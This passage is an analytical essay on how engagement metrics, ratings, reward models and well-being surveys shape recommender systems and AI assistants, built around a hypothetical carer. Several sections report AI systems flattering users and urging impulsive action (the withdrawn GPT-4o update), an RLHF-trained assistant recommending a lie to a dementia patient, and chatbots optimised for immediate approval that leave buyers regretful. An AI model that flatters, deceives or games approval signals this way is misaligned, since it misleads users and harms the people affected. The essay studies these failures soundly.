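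The difference matters most in W. Suppose Ana's alternative to the app this evening is to sit with her father, who is restless. If W includes only what this does for her own life, it may be only 0.5 for the length of one clip, because sitting with him is tiring. A clip worth 2 then leaves her 1.5 ahead. If W also includes what she owes him, it may be 3, and the same clip leaves her 1 behind. Even if the company adopted the model and corrected perfectly for impulse, it could reach opposite conclusions about whether to keep her watching, depending on what it included in W.

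The distinction between impulsive and considered action is also different from the one between self-interest and concern for others. When her father calls, Ana is often out of bed before she has thought about it. On Thursday she kept scrolling partly because she cares about the field. A designer who treated every quick reaction as a lapse of self-control would misunderstand both behaviors.

A cause raises a further difficulty, because in the model a clip's value comes from watching it. The groundwater report may matter only when the county reads Ana's objection a year later. One could count the report's expected usefulness in its value today, but someone would have to estimate that usefulness, and Ana's viewing record would not be enough to do so.

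### Good hours minus hours on the site

Outside academia, the complaint about regretted hours became a campaign called "Time Well Spent". Its best-known spokesman was Tristan Harris, a former technology entrepreneur who co-founded it. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk at Stanford, Harris (2017) argued that human brains are no match for the engineers and designers who compete for people's attention.

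The measurements came largely from Joe Edelman, a philosopher and programmer. According to RadicalxChange's *Joe Edelman*, he developed metrics at Couchsurfing, a site that matches travellers with people willing to put them up, and coined "Time Well Spent" as the name for a family of metrics. Couchsurfing's measure, which Harris described in a talk in 2014, was roughly this:

net good hours = hours together that people rate as good − hours spent on the site

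If a guest and a host enjoy 20 hours together after spending 4 hours on the site, the net result is 16 hours. If a better search page cuts the 4 hours to 1, the net result rises to 19. An engagement metric would count the same change as a loss of 3 hours. The measure also depends on events away from the screen, which the company can learn about only by asking users.

Suppose a company applied this measure to Ana. Its assistant deals with the pharmacy for her, which frees an hour that she spends with her father, and on Sunday the company asks her whether the hour was well spent. She may say yes even if she was miserable throughout, because she owed it to him. Here the measure does better than a score of her feelings, since it can take her commitment to him into account.

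The measure depends on Ana's own verdict, as two versions of the same night show. In both, she sits with her father from three until four, believes that he is calm, and later calls the hour well spent. In the first version he is comfortable, but in the second he has a toothache that he can't describe, and she misses it. She owes him care that meets his needs, and in the second version he doesn't get it. The measure credits one hour in both cases, so by the invariance test it cannot register the difference. It can also undercount: if Ana did what she owed him but is so worn out by Sunday that she calls the hour wasted, the hour counts for nothing.

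Hours are also an awkward unit for her other goals. Refusing to lie takes no time, so it would not count at all. A ten-minute phone call that gets the hearing postponed would count for less than a pleasant afternoon of leafleting. If the waste company had gone bankrupt in the first month of the campaign, Ana would have got what she wanted and lost hundreds of hours that she might later have called well spent.

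The wording of the question matters too. In Wright's (2022) interview, *Joe Edelman on Designing Meaningful Things*, Edelman separated "ideological commitments", such as wanting fairness in hiring, from "sources of meaning", which are what a person finds meaningful in their own work and relationships. By respecting users' values, he meant respecting their sources of meaning. In one of his examples, a parent who is honest with a child may be setting an expectation for the family, which he counts as an ideological commitment, or may find it meaningful to be honest at that moment. He thought the behaviour could look the same in both cases, but that the parent could easily say which it was.

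Ana's refusal to lie to her father could be either, and may change from night to night. If she were surveyed on whether the evening was meaningful, she might say yes on Monday and no on Tuesday, although she kept to her principle both nights.

Edelman told Greenberg (2024), in *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning*, that political fights are a real and good part of life, and that sources of meaning are the underlying reasons for them. On this view, a good survey would pick up whatever makes Ana care about the field. That seems plausible, and it would help a company understand her. But the survey would still record how meaningful she finds the campaign, which could be high even if she loses.

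### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook adopted the phrase in January 2018. Bonnington (2018) reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the time people spent there to be "time well spent". The company would show more posts from friends and family and, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), less non-advertising content from publishers and brands. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed at the time, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that the aim was for people to connect more with each other and consume less media in isolation.

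*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) divides such changes into three steps. A company names an outcome it wants, turns it into a metric, and adjusts the ranking to raise the metric. The metric can differ greatly from the outcome, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that the people who define the metric have considerable influence over what the system does. Couchsurfing's metric had included people's judgments of how they had spent their time, whereas Facebook's new ranking relied on predicted behaviour. Mosseri explained that it would predict which posts users might want to interact with their friends about, and show those higher in the feed.

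Inside the company, the metric was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. According to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which drew on internal documents, it gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took into account how the people involved knew each other. Under the point values the Wall Street Journal published in September 2021, a like earned 1 point, a plain reshare or a reaction such as an angry face earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30.

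Under those points, ten long comments in a quarrel about the landfill earn 300, while a post thanking everyone who came to the hearing earns 40 if forty people like it. The metric did give causes some credit, since a neighbour's acceptance of an invitation to the hearing would also have earned points, whether or not the neighbour turned up.

People disagree about why Facebook made the change. In his Alignment Forum profile, Edelman credits his survey-based metrics with leading directly to changes in Facebook's ranking. Alpert (2018), a Facebook employee who did not work on the feed, guessed that staff measure likes, comments and time, then find in their research that people who passively consume a lot are less happy, and so look for a better metric. CNN Business's documents suggest instead that engagement had been falling and the company wanted to reverse the decline quickly. Facebook could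 have had both motives. Zuckerberg said publicly in January 2018 that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, which is hard to explain if he cared only about engagement.

The Journal reported that Facebook's own researchers had found unhealthy side effects in political and news content, and that some European political parties had told the company they were posting more negative material because the new ranking rewarded it. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing long before it existed, which is true but doesn't answer the parties' complaint about what they now had to post to get seen. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* treats MSI as a "wellbeing" metric, though it seems fairer to say that Facebook announced a well-being goal and then measured replies. The paper adds that, three years on, the leaked documents still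 showed many ways in which social media harmed users.

### What platforms said in 2025 and 2026

X has been the most open about its formula. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that the company published the code for its main feed on 20 January 2026 and had removed the features its engineers had designed by hand. A model named Phoenix now predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post, and X describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions.

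The code X released shows that the platform ranks posts by predicted engagement, but not which past behaviour the model learned from. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that X had not disclosed which user interactions it trained the model on, or from what period. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also criticised the lack of information about the training data and the final model.

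OpenAI said in August 2025 that it cared less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people left having done what they came to do. Meta still reports time spent. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that better recommendations had raised it by 5 per cent on Facebook and 6 per cent on Instagram in a single quarter, and he presented the increase as a sign of quality. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, such an increase could come from better posts or from posts that are merely harder to stop reading.

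## Satisfaction ratings

A company can ask people whether they stayed longer because the posts were better. Ana's answer can reflect things her viewing time doesn't show. She might give five stars to a dull video about groundwater because it helped with her objection, or a thumbs-down to a soothing answer because it told her to lie.

### Predicting the stars people would give

YouTube turned to ratings after finding problems with two simpler signals. It first relied on clicks, but a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match may click on one video after another of people just talking about it. In 2012 the company added viewing time, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But viewing time also includes late nights of aimless watching, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

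Most people don't fill in a survey for every video, so YouTube uses the answers it gets to train a model that predicts what everyone else would say. The company says its system follows no set formula, but a simple version would multiply the length of a video by the chance of a high rating. If Ana would watch either of two ten-minute videos to the end, they tie on viewing time. But if the model gives the first a 70 per cent chance of four stars or more and the second a 40 per cent chance, the first gets 7 minutes of valued watchtime and the second gets 4.

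YouTube tests the model by comparing its predictions with survey answers left out of its training. This measures how well the model predicts star ratings, but not whether the ratings are a good guide to anything else. The test answers also come only from people who fill in surveys, so they can't show how everyone else would have answered.

YouTube doesn't always follow its viewers' ratings. Some people may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company demotes such videos. It relies on trained evaluators who judge, among other things, whether a video is misleading or could cause harm, which satisfaction ratings don't measure.

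### Fitting a reward to choices between replies

Companies that train assistants often ask people to choose between two replies instead of giving a star rating. Suppose Ana asks an assistant what to say when her father asks when his wife will be home. Reply A suggests telling him "soon". Reply B suggests asking him about her without saying she is coming. A hundred readers compare the two, and 60 choose A.

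With the logistic function written out, the reward model predicts such choices from the two replies' scores as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.8, the difference is 0.4. Since exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, the formula gives a probability of 1/1.67, or 60 per cent, which matches the readers' choices. Engineers fit the reward model by adjusting it until its probabilities match the choices in thousands of such pairs as closely as possible.

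The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to both would leave it at 60 per cent, so no particular score marks a reply as bad. If reply B had suggested saying that his wife was staying with her sister, both replies would suggest a lie, and the model would learn which lie readers liked better. The formula also does not account for how strongly readers feel. A choice made by someone who thinks it is unforgivable to lie to a man with dementia counts the same as one made by someone who slightly prefers B's wording.

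Training the assistant on these scores, if it reaches its optimum, multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, the odds of A become exp(4), or about 55 to 1. Choosing between these two replies, the assistant would suggest the lie 98 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of readers preferred the honest reply.

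If Ana had written that she would not lie to her father, most readers would probably have chosen B, and the model could have learned from their choices. But people tend to leave out principles they take for granted.

### What raters know when they answer

| Rating | Who answers | About what | When | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars for a video | Viewers who fill in the survey | One video | After watching | What was in the video |
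| Thumbs on a reply | Users who choose to press a button | One reply | Often straight away | The conversation so far |
| Choice between replies | A user or a hired reader | Which of two replies is better | Usually before anyone acts on either | The request and both replies |

Just as nobody asks Ana's father about replies that affect him, nobody asks her neighbours about the advice she gets on her campaign.

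In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of ratings matters. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given at the end of each conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model stood in for human raters during training.

They then recruited 200 people online and had each of them shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the chatbot which products met it. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

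| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgments | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgments after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A company that saw only the first ratings would have found almost no difference between the chatbots and slightly preferred the one people were far more likely to regret listening to.

The experiments used small models, and buyers learned the outcome within minutes. Ana may wait a year to find out whether the county accepted her objection, and she may never know whether saying "soon" would have left her father more anxious. Liang and colleagues define a user's utility by her preferences and what happens in the world after the conversation, so it could in principle include whether the landfill opens. But their experiments counted only whether the product met the buyer's requirement and how its price compared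 with the cheapest suitable one. Covering Ana's goals would require simulating what happens to the field and to her father.

### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users to compare what people engage with and what they say they want (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

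The researchers built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user wanted most out of these roughly twenty. They scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and broke ties at random.

Milli and colleagues measured differences from the chronological feed in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a typical difference between one user's feed and the average. Tweets in Twitter's ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility across political lines, by 0.24. Users wanted these tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but wanted the political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The feed based on users' answers was much closer to the chronological one, differing by 0.11 for anger and 0.05 for hostility, according to the supplement to the 2023 preprint.

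But nearly all of this reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 34 per cent of political tweets in Twitter's ranking and 33 per cent in the feed based on users' answers, which also contained fewer tweets from the other side. Some users may have answered out of loyalty, which Sen counted as a kind of commitment, so their ratings may have reflected aims beyond their own well-being. The ratings also didn't include the views of the people under attack.

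The researchers also tried subtracting half a point from the score of every tweet that was hostile across political lines. In practice, this only decided between tweets that a user had rated equally. Attacks on the other side fell from 33 to 17 per cent of political tweets, and the feed satisfied users' stated preferences just as well. The feed with the penalty is clearly better for someone whose cause is a less hostile public debate, but users' ratings alone gave no reason to choose it.

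The experiment could reorder only about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. With more posts to choose from, people might have welcomed civil posts from the other political side. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

Milli and colleagues also report on a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. The experts said this can make users more likely to come back. Engagement still has more influence, partly because companies have far more clicks than survey answers to learn from.

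### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, but called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

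A small change in how the signals are weighted can change which reply training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.8 points higher. Training favours the frank reply as long as the thumbs signal has less than five-eighths of the main signal's weight. Above that, it favours the flattering reply, even if users' opinions haven't changed.

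User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tries new models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between replies and how much they use the product. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Users may well have sincerely liked it, since people trust and prefer chatbots that justify their convictions, according to WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study* (2026).

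In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said that no single default could suit all the preferences of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. By August, OpenAI said in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback, though it didn't explain what had changed, and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness so as not to rely only on whether people liked an answer in the moment.

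In February 2026, YouTube's help page listed "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the two goals of the site's recommendation algorithm. A company that waits longer before asking a user about their satisfaction could learn that they regret following some advice, but it would still be asking only the user.

### Whether users consider other people in their ratings

Defenders of ratings can answer that users are free to consider other people when they rate a reply. Ana can approve of a reply because it is honest or because it will help her father, even if following it will make her evening harder. Her rating can therefore reflect a commitment, which a measure of her comfort cannot.

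There is some evidence that people do approve of posts for such reasons. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared how each of 715 American users of X ranked 19 basic values, including caring for others, tradition and protecting nature, with the values expressed in the posts that X promoted and in the posts that users liked, reposted or replied to.

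The average agreement between Democrats' stated values and their behaviour was 0.25 for likes, 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies, on a scale from −1 (complete opposition) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). For Republicans, the figures were 0.22, 0.28 and 0.06. X's ranking tended to promote posts that went against users' stated values, with an average of −0.15. A like expresses approval more clearly than a reply does, so these results suggest that deliberate approval reflects more of what people care about. But the agreement is modest, and the figures for behaviour come from only 961 actions by 149 people. Liking a post about protecting nature also doesn't show that a person has done anything to protect it.

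Ratings can cover Ana's goals only if she uses them to express more than her own satisfaction. Whether she does can depend on how the question is worded. Asking whether a video was satisfying may get a different answer from asking whether it was "good for the world", a phrase Facebook has used in a survey about posts.

She would also have to know enough to judge a reply when she rates it. She can usually see whether a reply tells her to lie, so ratings may work reasonably well for the principle against lying. But she can't judge advice about the landfill without knowing what the county will decide, or advice about her father's care without knowing what he needs, which he can't always tell her.

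Even then, the company would need a model that could detect when her reasons differ from most other users'. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 readers preferred the honest reply, but the trained assistant suggested the lie almost every time.

Ana would also have to consider people who don't share her goals. If the county refuses the landfill, the waste company may apply to build it outside the next town. The interests of the people who live there affect the rating only if someone asks them or Ana thinks of them when she gives it.

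## Subjective well-being scores

A rating covers one video or one reply, but a well-being questionnaire covers Ana's life in general, so it could pick up the slow effects of advice she liked at the time. Governments use such questionnaires in national surveys, and economists have used them to study how leaving Facebook affects people. Whether a score can reflect Ana's aims for other people depends first on the questions.

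### Mood, satisfaction and the ladder

The WHO-5 is a mood questionnaire that Per Bech developed at a Danish psychiatric centre in the 1990s. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2024) has republished it for anyone to use. People report how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and had days filled with things that interested them. Each answer scores from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and multiplying the total by four gives a score out of 100.

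Suppose Ana's father has called for her every night for two weeks. She might give herself 2 for cheerfulness, 1 for calm, 2 for energy, 0 for waking rested and 4 for interest, since the campaign is going well. Her total would be 9, or 36 out of 100. If she had worn earplugs, she might have answered 3, 2, 3, 4 and 4, for a total of 16, or 64 out of 100. A score below 50 is a suggested sign of poor mental well-being, and a doctor would be right to worry about a carer who scores 36. But a company that trained an assistant to raise this score would be training it to recommend the earplugs.

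The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, measures satisfaction with life as a whole, according to the Harvard School of Public Health. People rate five statements from 1 to 7: that their life is close to their ideal, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have gotten the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live it over. The copy hosted by the University of Connecticut, *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), lists a total of 20 as neutral and 26 to 30 as satisfied.

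None of the five statements mentions another person. But Ana may count a field without a landfill among the important things she wants, so her answer to the fourth statement can reflect her cause better than any answer on the WHO-5. If the county refuses the landfill and she raises that answer from 3 to 6, her total rises by 3 points on a scale with a 30-point range.

The Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril, is a single question. People imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at step 10 and the worst at step 0, and say where they stand. Ana decides what the best possible life contains, so she could include her father's comfort and never having lied to him. But she gives only one number, so if it fell from 6 to 5, nobody could tell from the score whether her father is worse or her back hurts.

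### Questions about other people and about acting well

Some psychologists think living well involves more than good moods and satisfaction, and they call this broader idea eudaimonic well-being. Scalas (2023) lists the PERMA-Profiler and Diener's Flourishing Scale among the questionnaires that measure it.

The letters of PERMA stand for Martin Seligman's five parts of well-being: positive emotion, engagement (absorption in an activity), relationships, meaning and accomplishment. In *The PERMA-Profiler*, Butler and Kern (2016) collected more than 700 possible questions and cut them to 15, three for each part. They added eight more on subjects such as loneliness and physical health.

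Butler and Kern counted giving support to others as part of relationships when they were collecting questions, but the three relationship questions in the finished version are about getting help when one needs it, feeling loved, and being satisfied with one's relationships. These questions don't cover the support Ana gives her father, which is far more than he can give back. The accomplishment questions suit her better because one is about how often she can handle her responsibilities, and she would probably think of her father when she answered it.

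Two of the eight statements in Diener's Flourishing Scale are that the person actively contributes to other people's happiness and well-being, and that she is a good person who lives a good life. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's measure has twelve questions, including two on character and virtue. In one, people rate how true it is that they always act to promote good, even in difficult situations. The other is about giving up some happiness now for more later. This is closer to prudence than to commitment in Sen's sense, since the later happiness is presumably the person's own.

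| Questionnaire | Questions | About other people | About acting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | 5 | None | None |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | 5 | None | None |
| Cantril ladder | 1 | None | None |
| PERMA-Profiler | 23 | Getting help, feeling loved, satisfaction with relationships, loneliness | Handling responsibilities, at most |
| Flourishing Scale | 8 | Supportive relationships, contributing to others, being respected | Being a good person |
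| VanderWeele's measure | 12 | Contentment with relationships | Promoting good in all circumstances |

Two of the six questionnaires include fairly direct questions about acting well, and one of those also covers doing good to others. Both record only what the respondent believes about herself. Suppose Ana persuades a neighbour to have his well water tested, and later hears only that he did so and is grateful. The water is contaminated. If the laboratory detects this, his family stops drinking it, but if the laboratory mixes up the samples, they keep drinking it. Ana gives the same answer about contributing to others in both cases, so by the invariance test the Flourishing Scale cannot measure whether she helped anyone.

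Ana's beliefs about herself also depend on her mood and modesty. A tired carer may feel that nothing she does is enough, and rate her contribution lower than someone who does much less would rate theirs. Because Ana is honest, she can hardly claim that she always promotes good in all circumstances, while someone less honest might give himself a 10.

Of the things Ana cares about, these questionnaires probably measure her principle best, because she knows whether she lied to her father. But the closest statement on them is about being a good person in general, and one lie in a month might not change her answer.

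Adding up the answers is also a problem, because more comfort can make up for less care for others. Suppose Ana starts leaving her father alone in the evenings. On the Flourishing Scale, she lowers her answer about contributing to others from 6 to 4, and her answer about being a good person from 6 to 5. But she now sleeps better and sees friends, so she adds 1 point for relationships, 1 for interest in her daily activities and 2 for optimism, which leaves her total 1 point higher than before.

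### From a survey answer to a reward

A company could use any of these questionnaires to choose between two versions of an assistant. To train the assistant on the answers, it would need a score for each conversation. It could survey some users before a conversation and again two weeks later, and train a model to predict the change from the transcript:

V(c) = expected value of (score two weeks later − score before), given conversation c

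Like YouTube's model of star ratings, V can estimate the answers of users who never fill in surveys, and engineers can use it as a reward.

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that ratings of single replies aren't enough and that assistants should be trained on long-term outcomes. For example, a user keeps asking whether someone is interested in her, and each time the assistant reassures her that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply may be fine on its own, but after weeks of them she has put off looking honestly at her situation.

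They describe three kinds of signal that could do better. The one that takes the least work is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's perspective, though someone would have to check that this behaviour leads to the outcomes that matter. A model like V takes more work because it needs follow-up data. Comparing whole conversations by how they turned out, and preferring those that ended in less regret or more clarity, takes the most.

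Engineers can also use a model like V during a conversation. For example, it might predict no change when Ana starts typing, +2 points after the first reply, −1 after the second and +5 after the third. If the reward for each reply is the change in the forecast, the rewards are +2, −3 and +6. They add up to +5, the last forecast minus the first, so the assistant cannot get extra reward by lowering the forecast and then raising it again. Anderson and colleagues recommend a technique of this kind, called potential-based shaping, because it gives more frequent feedback without changing which behaviour is best. They add that it does not help decide which outcome to aim for.

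The delay between surveys makes it hard to tell which conversations affected a well-being score. In the two weeks before the second survey, Ana may have forty conversations with the assistant, while her father gets an infection and the county moves the hearing. All forty conversations are then judged by one score, which may also reflect those other events. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and warn that training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful.

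The company would also get too few answers to detect small improvements. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions takes about 16/d² answers per version. Detecting an improvement of 0.05 standard deviations therefore takes about 6,400 answers per version. If one user in twenty replies, the company has to survey about 128,000 users per version.

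A model trained on so little data can easily confuse the effect of the advice with differences between the people asking for it. People who ask about dementia are likely to have hard weeks whatever the assistant writes. If a company rewarded the predicted score rather than the change in it, the assistant might end up steering Ana away from talking about her father. Rewarding the change helps, but some people's lives are getting worse anyway, and an assistant that keeps their scores level gets no credit even though it may have done them a lot of good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomized trial of a well-being chatbot for students, set out to distinguish raising well-being from preventing a decline. Making that distinction takes a comparison group, which a company would not have for each conversation.

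### Advice people followed without lasting gains

Scores may barely change even when people act on an assistant's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, who each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. The eight groups differed in whether the model had extra safety instructions, was told to give specific advice, and knew personal details about the participant.

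About 95 per cent of participants returned two to three weeks later, and the researchers paid them £18 an hour to do so. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had talked about hobbies. The figure was 77.7 per cent when the model had personal details and 73.6 per cent when it did not.

The researchers measured well-being with ten questionnaires, including the WHO-5 and scales for sleep, anxiety and social well-being, and statistically derived one overall score from them. The table gives differences in how much that score changed from before the conversation, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

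| Comparison | Right after the conversation | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed a problem, against hobbies | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Followed advice, against did not | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| The same, within the hobbies group | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

These differences are small if the researchers scaled the score in the usual way, with a standard deviation of about 1. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse at first than those who talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no clear difference. Knowing personal details improved the later score by 0.05, but did not raise it above the hobbies group's score.

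People who followed the advice ended up with better scores than those who didn't. But the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies, so the gain may have come from being ready to make a change. A model like V, trained on these data, could learn that following advice goes with feeling better and reward the assistant for being persuasive.

The trial covered one conversation with one model, and the researchers filtered out replies that might be harmful. They also relied on people's own reports of what they had done. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied an actual choice, a donation that participants decided on after discussing it with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants judged the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the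 groups. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized models, cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

The advice may still have helped participants do something for other people. The trial cannot show whether it did, because it tested only whether the advice improved participants' own well-being. Someone who asked about a quarrel with his sister may have apologized to her and made her much happier, but nobody surveyed her. If Ana had taken part, she might have learned a better way to calm her father at night and still been just as tired two weeks later.

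### An opt-in mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues cite the trial as a reason to change what companies train for. They want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode that users can choose, trained and tested for long-term well-being rather than for users' approval of the next reply. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it.

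The trial gives this proposal only limited support. One conversation with an ordinary assistant did not improve well-being more than talking about hobbies did, but the trial didn't test an assistant trained for the long term.

Their idea of well-being is broader than a mood score. It includes less regret, better relationships, more accurate beliefs and steady progress towards goals. They would study the assistant using the PERMA-Profiler, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and outcomes specific to the decision a user faces. They would use follow-up surveys first for testing, and for training only once researchers had validated them.

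Other people come in mainly as constraints. Anderson and colleagues criticize current training for ignoring effects on anyone but the user, and want to add limits on harm to others, along with protection for shared facts and checks on which groups get agreement or criticism. In its simplest form, such a limit would be:

maximize the user's well-being, subject to harm to others ≤ h

A limit on harm would rule out advice that seriously hurt Ana's father. But if two plans for his evening both meet the limit, the one that is better for him scores no higher unless it is also better for Ana. The limit doesn't cover her cause either, since an assistant that never mentioned the landfill would harm nobody. It covers her obligation only if the company counts neglect as harm.

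Anderson and colleagues answer four objections, including that most people want an agreeable assistant and would find this one preachy. They reply that the mode would be optional and the default could stay as it is. That protects people who don't want the mode, but the people flattery harms most may be the least likely to turn it on. Another objection is that optimizing for well-being is paternalistic. They reply that users choose the role, see reasons tied to their own goals, and can overrule the assistant. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and say that someone should audit those too.

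Another objection is that long-term surveys are too noisy and too intrusive to train on. Supporters of these surveys agree that measurement is difficult, but point out that companies already train on engagement, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. This is a good reason to distrust engagement, but it doesn't show that surveys would work. Making the surveys optional would also leave even fewer answers.

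The remaining objection is that companies could get the same result by changing the product around the model instead of retraining it. Anderson and colleagues expect a model trained for approval to keep counteracting such changes. The GPT-4o update makes that seem plausible. A company could test it by comparing a retrained model with an ordinary one given careful instructions.

### Flourishing defined by the user

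In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, propose a broader goal for AI systems. Under "positive alignment", the systems would stay safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. The researchers call efforts to keep AI systems from doing harm "negative alignment", and compare them to psychology for most of the twentieth century, which focused on illness and offered less insight into what makes a life good.

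They also think that avoiding harm already involves value judgments that people overlook. For example, assistants refuse to help build a bomb but may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, even though that also raises ethical questions.

Laukkonen and colleagues expect a flourishing life to combine pleasure, fulfilled desires, the goods on an objective list and the exercise of virtues, and they don't choose a single theory of well-being. They want users and communities to set the goals, rather than have developers decide what flourishing is for everyone. They also think someone who wants an assistant that simply follows instructions should be able to have one. They call this approach "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition".

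This lets Ana include more of what matters to her than any of the questionnaires do. She could tell an assistant that a good life for her includes caring for her father, not lying to him and keeping the landfill out, even if she sleeps badly. If the company accepted all of that, it would be supporting what Sen called her agency and calling it flourishing.

But her neighbour may want the landfill because it would give him a job, and he can define his flourishing too. Two assistants that each supported their own user would write better objections and better replies, but the county couldn't use either user's definition to decide where to put its waste. Laukkonen and colleagues recognize that values conflict and want many centres of oversight rather than one, but they don't claim to have a full solution.

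They also have to say how a company would know its assistant had succeeded. They want developers to include flourishing in the tests that models must pass, and note that tests for positive outcomes are only beginning to appear. If such a test used a questionnaire like VanderWeele's, the company would measure Ana's flourishing by her beliefs about herself, however she defined flourishing.

### What it concedes to count goal progress

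Anderson and colleagues come closest to Sen's distinction when they list progress towards goals among the outcomes of well-being. Suppose Ana turns on their mode and tells the assistant she wants to stop the landfill. Over three months it helps her file her objection and get the hearing postponed, which is progress towards her goal. But she feels worse because she is up late reading about groundwater, and her WHO-5 score falls from 52 to 40.

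If progress matters only as a sign that the user is doing well, the company should ignore it here, because the WHO-5 measures that more directly and indicates the opposite. If the company should still count those months at least partly as a success, it is valuing an aim that matters to Ana apart from how she feels. Raz could call that aim part of her well-being, provided that keeping the landfill out is worthwhile, and Sen would call it agency, but a mood score is not enough on either view.

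Anderson and colleagues don't say how much progress should make up for twelve lost points. They want separate targets whose weights shift with the context and the role the user has chosen. Most of their examples concern the user's own life, such as an athlete who endures discomfort for a personal best, so it isn't clear that they had goals like Ana's in mind, though they don't exclude such goals. They also want the assistant to justify its disagreements by the user's stated goals. A coach could tell Ana that her angry posts are losing her support at the county, even if writing them would make her feel better.

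The company would still have to measure Ana's progress. The PERMA-Profiler includes a question about how often people feel they are making progress towards their goals. She might answer 8 out of 10 on the day her objection goes missing at the county office.

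## Whether a happiness score already counts what people do for others

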